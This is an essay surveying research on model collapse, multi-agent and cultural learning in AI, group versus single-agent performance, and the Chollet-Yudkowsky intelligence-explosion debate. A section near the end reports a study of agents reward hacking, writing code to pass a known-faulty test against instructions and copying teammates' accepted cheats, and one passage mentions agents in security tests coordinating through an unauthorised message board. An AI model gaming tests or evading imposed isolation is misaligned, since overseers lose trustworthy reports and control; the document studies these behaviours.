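A language model can generate data by writing text for its successor to train on. Suppose the successor sees M samples, and a certain idea appears in each with probability q. The chance that it appears in none of them is:

(1 − q)^M

If each model learns from 1,000 samples of the previous model's output, an idea that occurs once in a thousand samples has a 37% chance of vanishing in a single generation. For an idea that occurs once in a hundred, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. If each model only reproduces the frequencies it saw, a lost idea never returns, and the losses continue until one idea is left. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this "model collapse" in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Common material can last a long time. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a model takes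 to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

Shumailov and colleagues also trained successive generations of a small language model, each on text produced by the one before. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth generation wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random tenth of the original human text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

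Developers have no reason to throw the human text away. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirms that models degrade when generated text replaces the original data, but finds that they don't when the generated text is added to that data. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and three co-authors found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers, and they think the most alarming predictions rest on unrealistic set-ups. But they accept that there is a real risk of losing rare cases, which is the risk that matters for innovation because a new idea is always rare at first.

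Adding more models does not automatically help. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another's output. A model can train entirely on another model's text without collapsing if that other model draws only on stable sources, but errors from unstable sources can spread through the network. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) reports that having different models instead of one offers some protection.

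Selection can do more than slow the decline. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which generated data that had passed a check was much better for training than unchecked data, and in some settings better than the full set of human-written examples. So a model can learn from its own output if something reliably separates good output from bad. The dispute is over whether only a society can do this.

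### Competition, relationships and merging

Besides a supply of good examples, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want "compounding innovation", in which using one discovery changes the world so that another becomes worth making. A learner in such a world doesn't have to choose between using what it knows and exploring, because its old solutions keep failing as other learners improve. The researchers find three sources of such innovation in biology.

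Competition is the simplest way that interacting learners create new things to learn. As a population grows, more individuals compete for the obvious food supply, and those that can live on something else do better. Predators and prey also make each other adapt. When cheetahs get faster, faster gazelles are more likely to survive. But competitors can also keep changing without improving, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy loses to another. Programs that train against themselves can do the same if they forget how to beat their old strategies, so engineers make them play many past versions. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that even then, two very skilled opponents with directly opposed interests have only a narrow range of strategies left.

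Relationships add new problems once individuals recognise one another. They can trade favours, so an individual can gain by cheating. Being able to spot cheats then becomes useful, as does being able to cheat without being spotted. Individuals can also learn from successful companions. Such copying spreads discoveries but doesn't produce new ones, and because it is usually easier than inventing, a group can end up with too many imitators.

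The third source is the merging of units into a larger one, as when cells formed bodies or insects formed colonies. The larger unit can divide up the work and suppress conflict by controlling what its parts experience. It also tends to make its parts simpler. Cells in an organ cannot survive alone, and the specialised castes of social insects have smaller brains. People are unusual because language lets them coordinate in large groups while remaining capable individuals who can move between groups.

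Each source therefore stalls in its own way. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conjecture that a system with all three would be more likely to succeed, but they have not built one. The biological record shows that interaction can produce intelligence over billions of years, but it does not rule out a shorter route for engineers.

### A history of hide-and-seek

Leibo and colleagues use "autocurriculum" to mean a sequence of problems that learners create for one another as they improve. The best-known example is OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which simulated players competed at hide-and-seek among walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if any was visible, and the seekers' rewards were the reverse. Players earned nothing for touching a box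 or a ramp. The hiders had the first 40% of each game to prepare.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to push boxes together and lock them in place as a shelter, which made chasing useless. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to move a ramp up to the shelter and jump in. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building the shelter.

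The researchers expected the contest to end there. But by 380 million games, the seekers had discovered a quirk in the simulation that let a player move a box while standing on it. They brought a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

The ramps were there from the start, but using them became worthwhile only once the hiders had shelters. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained players that earned rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. These players moved the boxes a lot when the program measured novelty only by the boxes' positions, but much less when it also included rotation and speed. The researchers had to decide what was interesting, whereas in hide-and-seek the opponents' behavior determined what was worth learning.

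The sequence probably ends at six stages, because the world contains little else to exploit. The skills also transferred poorly. Networks trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than both comparison groups on three of five new tasks. On a shelter-building task, they learned slightly more slowly than networks starting from scratch, even though the hiders had built shelters during the game.

It is also doubtful that the players formed a society, because a single shared network controlled them all, though each saw the game from a different position. Players with separate networks went through the same six stages but needed more games. An arms race can therefore happen without different minds, though it evidently requires opposed goals.

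### Skills passed down the generations

Competition gives learners new problems, but a culture also has to preserve the solutions. *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (Gemp, Anthony and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system that could learn a route by watching a person demonstrate it once, and proposes cultural evolution as a way to develop more general AI.

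In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such learning could accumulate. Each new learner shared a simulated world with the best member of the previous generation and could watch what it did. The older agent appeared less and less often, so the new learner eventually had to act alone. The new learner earned rewards for doing the task but not for imitation. The tasks were to learn a string of digits, to visit goals in a hidden order, and to find a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden.

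If R is the reward a learner achieves and T is the experience available to each of G generations, the researchers' test for accumulation was:

R(last generation, after T) > R(lone learner, after G × T)

This comparison is demanding because both sides get the same total experience. The generations performed better on all three tasks. In one version, each generation was a new network trained from scratch. On the digit task, the generations needed only one handover to outperform a lone network that had trained five times as long as one generation.

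Part of the advantage came from starting again. A network that trains for a long time can get stuck in behavior it learned early, and a new generation starts without it. Cook and colleagues found that resetting the last layers of a single network also improved it, though combining resets with generations worked best. On the route task, the new networks improved little after the second generation.

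On the digit task, learners that had trained with very accurate demonstrators unexpectedly accumulated less, apparently because they relied on copying and did not learn to explore. Demonstrators that made too many mistakes did not help either.

In a later experiment, the generations communicated in words. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a learner that works out the rules of an unfamiliar video game from its own play and from written advice. It scores each possible set of rules T by Bayes' rule:

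P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

E is the learner's experience and L is the advice. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that a player who believed T would write that advice. So "avoid yellow" raises the probability of any set of rules in which yellow objects kill.

Colas and colleagues ran chains of ten learners. Each learner had two lives in a game, then wrote advice for the next. Later generations outscored the first in all eight games that the first had not already mastered. In two of these games, scores sometimes fell again in later generations. One of those two games can be won in two ways, and a message that described only one way discouraged the next player from trying the other.

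The experiment did not repeat Cook's comparison, and its other results suggest that the chains might have done worse than lone learners. A typical lone learner solved all ten games within ten lives, half the number that a chain used. Advice clearly helped newcomers, who needed a median of 2.25 attempts with it instead of 4. This shows that knowledge can be passed on, but not that a chain can get further than one long-lived learner.

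Two papers from 2026 extend this work. *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* finds that simulated learners can gain flexible knowledge from an expert through simple cues, without working out what the expert is thinking. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* applies the idea to language models by training them in conversations with a teacher that knows more about the problem.

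### When models check one another

The closest thing to a ratchet among language models is the system in Zhuang's *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025). Four different small models attempt the same problems, and an answer survives only if the other three models all accept it. The models rank the surviving answers for clarity, store the best in a shared memory and then train on them. Zhuang removed one part of the system at a time and measured average accuracy on four tests, mostly of mathematics. The first and third rows below are averages of the four models' separate results.

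| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Models before training | 41.5% |
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Best method that trained each model alone | 50.4% |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without training on the stored answers | 45.5% |
| Without peer checking | 37.8% |

Peer checking mattered most. Without it, the models ended up worse than they started, as the research on collapse would predict. But the best solitary method achieved two thirds of the full system's gain, so most of the improvement did not depend on peers.

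The peers should differ so that they don't all accept the same wrong answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 30% of problems right, and that each of three checkers accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If the checkers err independently, 92% of the answers they all accept will be right. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 56%, the same as with one checker. Zhuang found that a mixed population improved faster than populations of similar models and plateaued at a higher level.

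### Practice without a society

Computers can also check answers, in which case a single model may be enough. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model sets tasks and solves them, while its environment checks that each task is valid and marks the solution. The system uses no outside examples. Such systems normally start from a language model that has already learned from human text, but their practice adds material that no person wrote.

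The model that sets the tasks has to make them neither too easy nor too hard for the solver. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), and when every attempt gets the same result, there is no better attempt to reinforce. A task it solves half the time therefore gives about five times as strong a signal as one it solves one time in twenty. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) rewards the task-setting model when the solver does badly. On its own, that rule would favour impossible tasks, which teach the solver nothing.

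*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses the method for realistic programming in Rust, with a formal checker that accepts a program only if it can prove the program meets its specification. Performance improved steadily with more generated questions and more rounds. The paper finds that the reliable checker and varied questions of suitable difficulty were both important.

Self-play supports the claim that learners must generate new data, but weakens the claim that they need a society to do it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues could still count self-play in their favour, because they already treat it as a kind of arms race. But one network playing two roles has no relationships, no culture and no outsiders to learn from, so calling it a society gives "social" a different meaning from the one Collins had in mind.

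### Where no program can check the answer

One substitute for a proof checker is a majority vote. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) treats a model's most common answer as correct when it has no better check. If the model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a majority of five independent answers is right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, and training on it reinforces the mistake. The method can make a model more consistent, but it cannot correct an error that the model makes most of the time.

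*G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for open-ended writing. It describes related methods that derive a reward from the model itself, for example from the probability it assigns to an answer. These methods face a similar difficulty, because a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) is more cautious about long tasks and uses rewards that split into separately checkable parts. That could cover a good deal of office work, such as whether a booking went through or the figures in a report add up, though whether the report was worth writing would be harder to split this way.

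People settle such questions partly by arguing with one another and watching what happens. The social version of the data-generation argument is most plausible here, because other people supply the check that a program cannot. But the experiments have hardly tested it. Zhuang chose mathematics because its clear right answers make peer checking practical, and that work doesn't show whether models could judge one another's taste or priorities as well as they judged one another's mathematics.

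Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues conceded that multi-agent algorithms "still fail at compounding innovation". Later experiments have made some progress. Cook's learners and Zhuang's models improved over several rounds, but on tasks the researchers had chosen, and in some cases the gains levelled off. None of these systems invented new kinds of problem, as human cultures do.

*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to testing this. It places language-model agents in a shared world where they can leave artifacts for others to find, and a separate AI system rates how new and complex the artifacts are. When agents could not see earlier artifacts, they built only short chains of successive improvements. Agents that could reuse artifacts made more complex ones on average, which is some evidence of accumulation. In at least one condition, however, the agents made many new artifacts but rarely built on earlier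 ones systematically. The models had also learned from human culture before the experiment, so some apparent inventions may have been recalled from training.

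## What groups of AI models have achieved

Some researchers expect the next large gain in AI to come from societies of machines, although nobody has yet built one that keeps inventing. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) present the most ambitious version of this view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think the popular picture of a single mind improving itself until it is godlike is almost certainly wrong. In their account, each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit and did not depend on better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions outlast their members. The Sumerian system of grain accounts worked even though the scribes who kept it did not understand its role in the economy.

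Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to involve billions of people and even more AI agents, working together in shifting combinations that they call "centaurs". An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. They want engineers to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. A courtroom works because "judge" and "jury" are roles that different people can fill, and they think large populations of agents will need similar roles.

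The history is selective. The growth of primate intelligence is usually explained by life in larger groups favouring larger brains, which would make it an upgrade to the individual, even if society caused it. The claim that advances in intelligence were social rather than individual fits writing, law and bureaucracy better, since they came long after human brains had reached their present size.

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that we should expect breakthroughs from groups because members who think differently search more of a problem, keep unpopular ideas alive, and can divide the work so that some take risks while others check. For decades most doctors blamed stomach acid for ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria, but a few dissenters kept working on the bacterial theory, which turned out to be right. Singer and Garzino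 Demo argue that these advantages come from the structure of hard problems, so machines should benefit as much as people do. But the members have to differ in useful ways, and language models trained on much the same text may not.

### Debate inside a single model

Evans and colleagues rely heavily on an experiment that two of them helped to run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems to two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to similar models without that training. They used another model to count four features of conversation in the written reasoning: asking and answering a question, changing perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them.

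After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's working was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to include a question and its answer, and 21 points more likely to include a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly objected to its own suggestions, while its counterpart never corrected itself and reached a wrong answer.

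To test whether the conversation helps, the researchers altered a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 while it was working. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature responded to words such as "Oh!" when a speaker reacts to someone else. The model had to combine a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model normally solved 27.1% of 1,024 such puzzles. It solved 54.8% when the researchers strengthened the feature and 23.8% when they suppressed it. Strengthening other, randomly chosen conversational features helped much less.

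The team also trained a small model by rewarding it only for right answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and its reasoning came to include more questions and more contrasting views, although the reward didn't encourage either. Partway through training, it began to use the word "we". In another experiment, some copies first learned from dialogues between several characters, and others from single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps of training, the first group got 38% right and the second 28%. A copy that had learned from neither eventually caught up with the dialogue group.

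These experiments are good evidence that a model reasons better when it questions itself, but weak evidence that it contains a society. A mathematician working alone also stops to write "wait, that can't be right". The supposed voices share the same parameters and see all of one another's working, so none of them can supply a fact that the others lack. The judging model was good at counting the speakers in transcripts of real debates, but all of those had at least two speakers, so the test does not show whether it can recognise one person thinking aloud.

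Ordinary checking might also explain much of the benefit, though probably not all of it. Strengthening the feature made the model check its results nearly six more times per puzzle, but in the researchers' statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for only about a fifth of the gain. That estimate depends on how accurately another model counted the checks.

Kim, Lai and colleagues take no position on whether a model's reasoning is a conversation in a simulated group or one mind imagining such a conversation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, count a model that reflects on its own work as a single agent, because one model makes every decision. Evans and colleagues go further and say that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. That is a broad conclusion to draw from altering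 one small model as it played an arithmetic game.

The debate could still be social in origin. Some psychologists have long thought that people learn to reason by internalizing conversations with others, and a language model is trained on a vast number of human arguments. If so, a model can get this benefit of society from text without belonging to a society, which counts against Collins's view that engineers must build social machines.

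### When a group is cleverer than its members

In *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a group has collective intelligence if it does better than its best member working alone. Let fᵢ(x) be the result of agent i on task x, and g the group's result when its n members interact in the way described by I. The condition is:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Beating the average member is not enough, because someone could get a better answer by asking the best member and ignoring the rest.

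The definition ignores how much computing a group uses. Ten agents may use ten times as much as one, and the best of them might do as well alone if it had all of that computing. A group can also meet the condition without any useful interaction. Suppose three models each solve 40% of a set of problems, and their successes are independent. Then 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the problems are solved by at least one model, and anyone who could always tell which answer was right would get that score even if the models never communicated.

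*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) tests whether a group of AI models can beat three increasingly hard baselines on the same budget: a single agent, a majority vote, and a score that counts a problem as solved if any of several separate attempts succeeds. A group that beats the last baseline has solved problems that the separate attempts did not.

In the best-known research on human groups, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported in 2010 that a single statistical factor predicted how well a group would do across many kinds of task, much as general intelligence does for individuals. According to Li and colleagues' summary, this factor depended more on members' social sensitivity and how they interacted than on individual ability.

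The psychologists Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017, reporting that members' IQ explained most of the differences between the groups they studied. Woolley and several co-authors replied in 2021 with a pooled analysis of 22 studies. They again found the factor, and again found that the way members worked together mattered more than their individual skill. Even if Woolley is right, a group could be consistently good at many tasks and still do worse on each than its best member would alone. The factor is evidence that interaction matters, but it doesn't show that groups usually meet Li's condition.

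### Two million agents on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than two million registered agents within months. Li and colleagues used it to test whether collective intelligence appears by itself when a very large number of agents can talk to one another. They added agents that looked like ordinary users and had them post three kinds of task.

| Task | Posts | Share with no outside reply | What the replies achieved |
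|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a very hard exam question | 2,158 | 98.4% | The discussion reached the right answer on 3 questions |
| Solve school arithmetic using facts spread over several comments | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts were right |
| Read the last number and continue the count | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 replies were right |

The exam questions came from Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models that commonly power the site's agents, answered 15.7% of them correctly by itself, and GPT-5.2 answered 7.0%. The Moltbook discussions reached the right answer on 0.14%, about a hundredth of Sonnet's score. That figure is the product of two others:

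35/2,158 × 3/35 = 1.6% × 8.6% = 0.14%

The first is the share of questions that anybody discussed, and the second is the share of those discussions that succeeded. If every question had received a discussion of the same quality, the site would have scored about 8.6%, so the lack of replies explains most of the hundredfold gap. But the discussions that took place also did worse than a single good model. They got three of 35 questions right, while on the same questions Sonnet got seven (20.0%) and GPT-5.2 got five (14.3%). These numbers are too small to show how much worse the discussions were.

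About three quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant, often just praise for an interesting question. Li and colleagues removed the comments that gave an answer and showed the rest to nine models as background. Three of the models then did better on the questions, five did worse and one did the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents are capable enough and that the main limit is sparse, shallow interaction. The arithmetic task is their best evidence, since agents that tried to combine the scattered facts nearly always succeeded. Discussions across the site rarely went beyond one round of replies. The counting task fits the conclusion less well, because most of the agents that did reply got it wrong or posted something unrelated.

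The test refutes the idea that numbers alone produce collective intelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about a society whose members have reasons to cooperate. Moltbook's agents gained nothing by answering exam questions, whereas the hide-and-seek players in OpenAI's experiment lost points if they ignored one another. Li and colleagues also did not compare Moltbook with a human forum, where 2,158 exam questions might not get many answers either. Agents with more at stake have organised themselves. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (Pappu, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's security tests in July 2026 shared discoveries and divided up work through an unauthorised message board.

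It is also unclear how much of Moltbook's content came from machines. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a site with no human users, but Ning Li points out in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) that anyone with the right access key could post in an agent's name. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots, which had inspired headlines about conscious machines, either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

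Some of the activity was certainly automatic. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, found an agent that posted a 601-character comment less than half a second after its previous one. Lewis also notes that Ning Li accepted that tens of thousands of agents were reading and answering one another, a finding that much of the press coverage ignored. Human involvement casts doubt on the site's most dramatic stories, but it is unlikely to explain why two million accounts left nearly all the exam questions unanswered.

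### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Teams designed by engineers can do much better, depending on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, holding the tools, instructions and computing constant. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately and pooled their results. In the second, they communicated directly with one another. The third had a coordinator that assigned and checked work, and the fourth had both a coordinator and direct communication between agents.

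Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts. Teams whose agents talked directly to each other scored 9.2% higher on a web-browsing task. But every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each step depends on the ones before. These are relative changes, so a 70% fall would take a score from 50% to 15%.

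A team must use part of its budget for coordination, and each message leaves out some of the sender's information. Separate analysts can examine a company's sales and its debts without much contact, but an agent planning step five needs the exact results of step four. Agents that worked separately also amplified one another's mistakes about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold when a coordinator checked the work.

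Teams helped less when a single agent was already good. When one agent could do more than about 45% of a task alone, adding others tended to lower the score. Kim, Gu and colleagues' formula picked the best arrangement of agents in 87% of the cases they held back to test it. The formula explained only 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better at choosing a type of team than at predicting how well the team will do.

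*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, such as the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain car. The single agent and each team had the same limit on reasoning, measured in tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write. The table gives average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

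| Token limit | One agent | Agents in sequence | Two agents debating | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

None of the systems could reason usefully with 100 tokens. With 1,000, the single agent did clearly better on average, and with 10,000, the debaters did almost as well as the single agent. The single agent also used fewer of its allotted tokens than the debaters did.

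Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem from information theory. Let C be everything the agent has in front of it, M the messages that a team would make from that material, and Y the right answer. Then:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Mutual information, written I, measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises, so an ideal reader should always prefer the full text.

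The theorem assumes an ideal reader, which real models are not. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the text with random words, a team working in sequence overtook the single agent, apparently because dividing the work helped it ignore the random words. The theorem also assumes that one agent could have had all the information, which is not the case when each agent starts with different facts. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* tested groups on tasks that included the card game Hanabi, in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The groups trained on their own output and kept improving for four to six generations. Group training worked better than training one agent alone when the information was split between agents.

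A group may not use what its members know. People in meetings tend to discuss facts everyone already has and overlook those that only one person knows, and researchers have found the same tendency in groups of language models.

Whether a group outperforms its best member also depends on the type of task. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents, using a classification of tasks from the psychology of human groups. On a disjunctive task, such as a riddle, the group succeeds if it adopts one member's right answer. Mixed teams did much better than their average member on these tasks but no better than their best. On a compensatory task, the group combines its members' estimates so that their errors can cancel out. When making rough numerical estimates, such as the number of piano tuners in a city, five small models did better together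 than any of them did alone.

The benefit of averaging depends on how different the errors are. If each of n estimates has a typical error σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the typical error of the average is:

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

A group of five models with unrelated errors cuts the typical error by 55%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the group cuts it by only 23%, and even an unlimited number of models could cut it by no more than 29%. Adding similar models therefore soon stops helping, but adding one that makes different mistakes can help a lot.

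Coordination also limits the size of a team, because the number of pairs that may need to coordinate grows faster than the number of agents. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 16 form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on building web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Token use measures efficiency, not the quality of the software, so a larger team could still be worth the extra tokens.

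### Organisation, computing or better models

Pappu and colleagues come closest to separating the possible sources of a team's gains. They used a team of three older models from different companies. One of the models reviewed records of the team's earlier attempts at 15 competition problems and proposed changes to the members' roles, the stages of their discussion and how they combined their work. The researchers kept the strategies that worked and used them unchanged on new math and physics problems.

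| System | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|
| Best member alone | 48.8% |
| Best member with the team's strategies and computing | 58.7% |
| Perfect choice among the members' separate answers | 59.0% |
| Whole team | 66.7% |

The team scored 17.9 points more than its best member. That member gained 9.9 of those points working alone, using as much computing as the team and working through the same strategies. The other 8.0 points probably came from differences between the members. On one problem that all three had got wrong, the first member supplied the key idea but miscounted, the second corrected the count, and the third checked the result. The team also did better than always picking the best of the members' separate answers would have done, so some of its solutions must have come from the interaction.

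This is the best evidence here that a group of models can achieve more than its members would through separate attempts. But Pappu and colleagues deliberately chose older models, because stronger ones would have solved nearly everything on several of the tests, leaving little room for improvement. It is therefore unclear whether the best models of late 2026 would gain as much on problems that are hard for them.

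The team's gains also depended on how easily its members could recognise good reasoning. A second team produced at least one right answer to 87.9% of the science and logic questions it was given, but chose a right answer only 72.8% of the time. Across eight tests, teams gained most over their best member where right reasoning was easiest to tell from wrong. So the lack of a reliable check, which limits single models on open-ended work, also limits teams.

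Other comparisons don't separate the effect of interaction from that of extra computing. *Collective Intelligence with Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three models which criticised and combined one another's answers beat the best of the three working alone, and credits their interaction. But the models working alone didn't get the extra rounds of criticism, so extra computing could explain some of the gain. *The Tower of Babel in artificial intelligence* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that a single agent with the same computing budget often matches or beats the team.

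Better individual models have raised scores more reliably than better teamwork. When Tran and Kiela ran successive versions of Google's Gemini without a token limit, newer versions generally improved both the single agent and the sequential team, but the team never gained a consistent lead. According to *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), earlier studies found that more capable models gain less from working with others, and that a team can hold back its strongest member. On Humanity's Last Exam, the best single model in Li's April test scored 15.7%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% in September. The conditions differed, but none of the equal-budget experiments found a gain from teamwork nearly that large.

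Comparisons at equal cost leave out time. Ten agents working in parallel may finish in a day what would take one agent more than a week, and a company may gladly pay extra for that speed. This could explain why developers use large teams even where a single agent would eventually do as well. Speed is a good reason to build teams, but it does not support the claim that intelligence itself has to be social.

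### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also pick up bad methods from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work.

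Agents copied cheats even after an AI reviewer had rejected them. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Vaid compares this to the way people follow what others in a group do, especially when the group approves. Approval seems to matter, because fewer agents copied the cheat when they read in the record that an audit had later reversed its acceptance. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass. When Vaid presented the cheat as an agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents used it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's, so most of the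 effect did not depend on the cheat coming from another agent.

Agents also did not always need a group to start cheating. In Vaid's teams, a third of the agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone with that sentence in their instructions, 30 cheated.

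The habit also mostly disappeared when the conversation ended. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. People who join a profession carry its standards into their next job, so this is a long way from socialisation as Collins describes it. However, developers could make such a habit permanent by training later models on the accepted work.

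The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same accepted cheat but reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, however, and mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than an OpenAI model did.

For models that do copy, the group's rules make a large difference, as Evans and colleagues would expect. After an honest teammate warned them, 20% of agents still cheated if the system had not yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it had. Vaid therefore recommends that a system accept work only after it passes tests the agents cannot see.

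## Whether one powerful mind could outpace a society

The teams in these experiments usually gained more from having better members than from organisation, so a good enough single mind might not need a team at all. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good's classic 1965 argument for this possibility. Good argued that because designing machines is one of the things clever people do, a machine cleverer than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion".

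François Chollet, who wrote the neural-network software Keras and later co-founded ARC Prize, made the strongest case that the obstacle is social. In "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion" (November 2017), he argued that the civilisation around it would hold back even a mind far better than ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had helped to popularise the idea of self-improving AI, answered nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes much of Chollet's essay.

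### Chollet's argument

Chollet begins by denying that general intelligence exists. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. He argues that humans and octopuses each have intelligence specialized for their own way of life, and he doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

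He then argues that a brain can do only what its surroundings allow. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke one language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. He thinks people with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional power, as they would if brains mattered most. He concludes that "our environment, not our brain" is the current bottleneck.

In his view, most human intelligence lies outside brains, in books, computers, mathematics and science, and no individual could build an AI cleverer than a person. Civilisation may build one after thousands of years of work by countless people, but that machine could not build its own successor alone either.

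Last, he argues that civilisation already improves itself, since better tools help people make better tools, but that the parts that haven't improved soon limit the pace. He thinks physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before, although scientists were training for longer and specialising more narrowly.

None of this implies that human-level AI needs a breakthrough. Chollet expected civilisation to produce superhuman AI eventually, but he disputed the idea that one machine could then race ahead by itself.

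### Which points survive Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky disposes of the theorem. It averages over every conceivable world, including worlds without any patterns, and ours has many. He uses Laplace's rule of succession to show how one method can be more general than another. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives this probability of heads on the next toss:

P(heads) = (M + 1)/(M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 67%. The rule adapts to a coin with any bias, while a forecaster who always says 73% does well only with coins that land heads about that often. A person is more general still, because they can also spot a repeating pattern, such as heads-tails-tails, which the rule misses. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and a machine could have more of it than people do.

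He is also right that differences between people tell us little about a mind far outside the human range. Even Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. Judging such a mind by the limits of exceptional people is like a chimpanzee concluding that humans would never reach the Moon because the cleverest chimpanzee failed to build a rocket.

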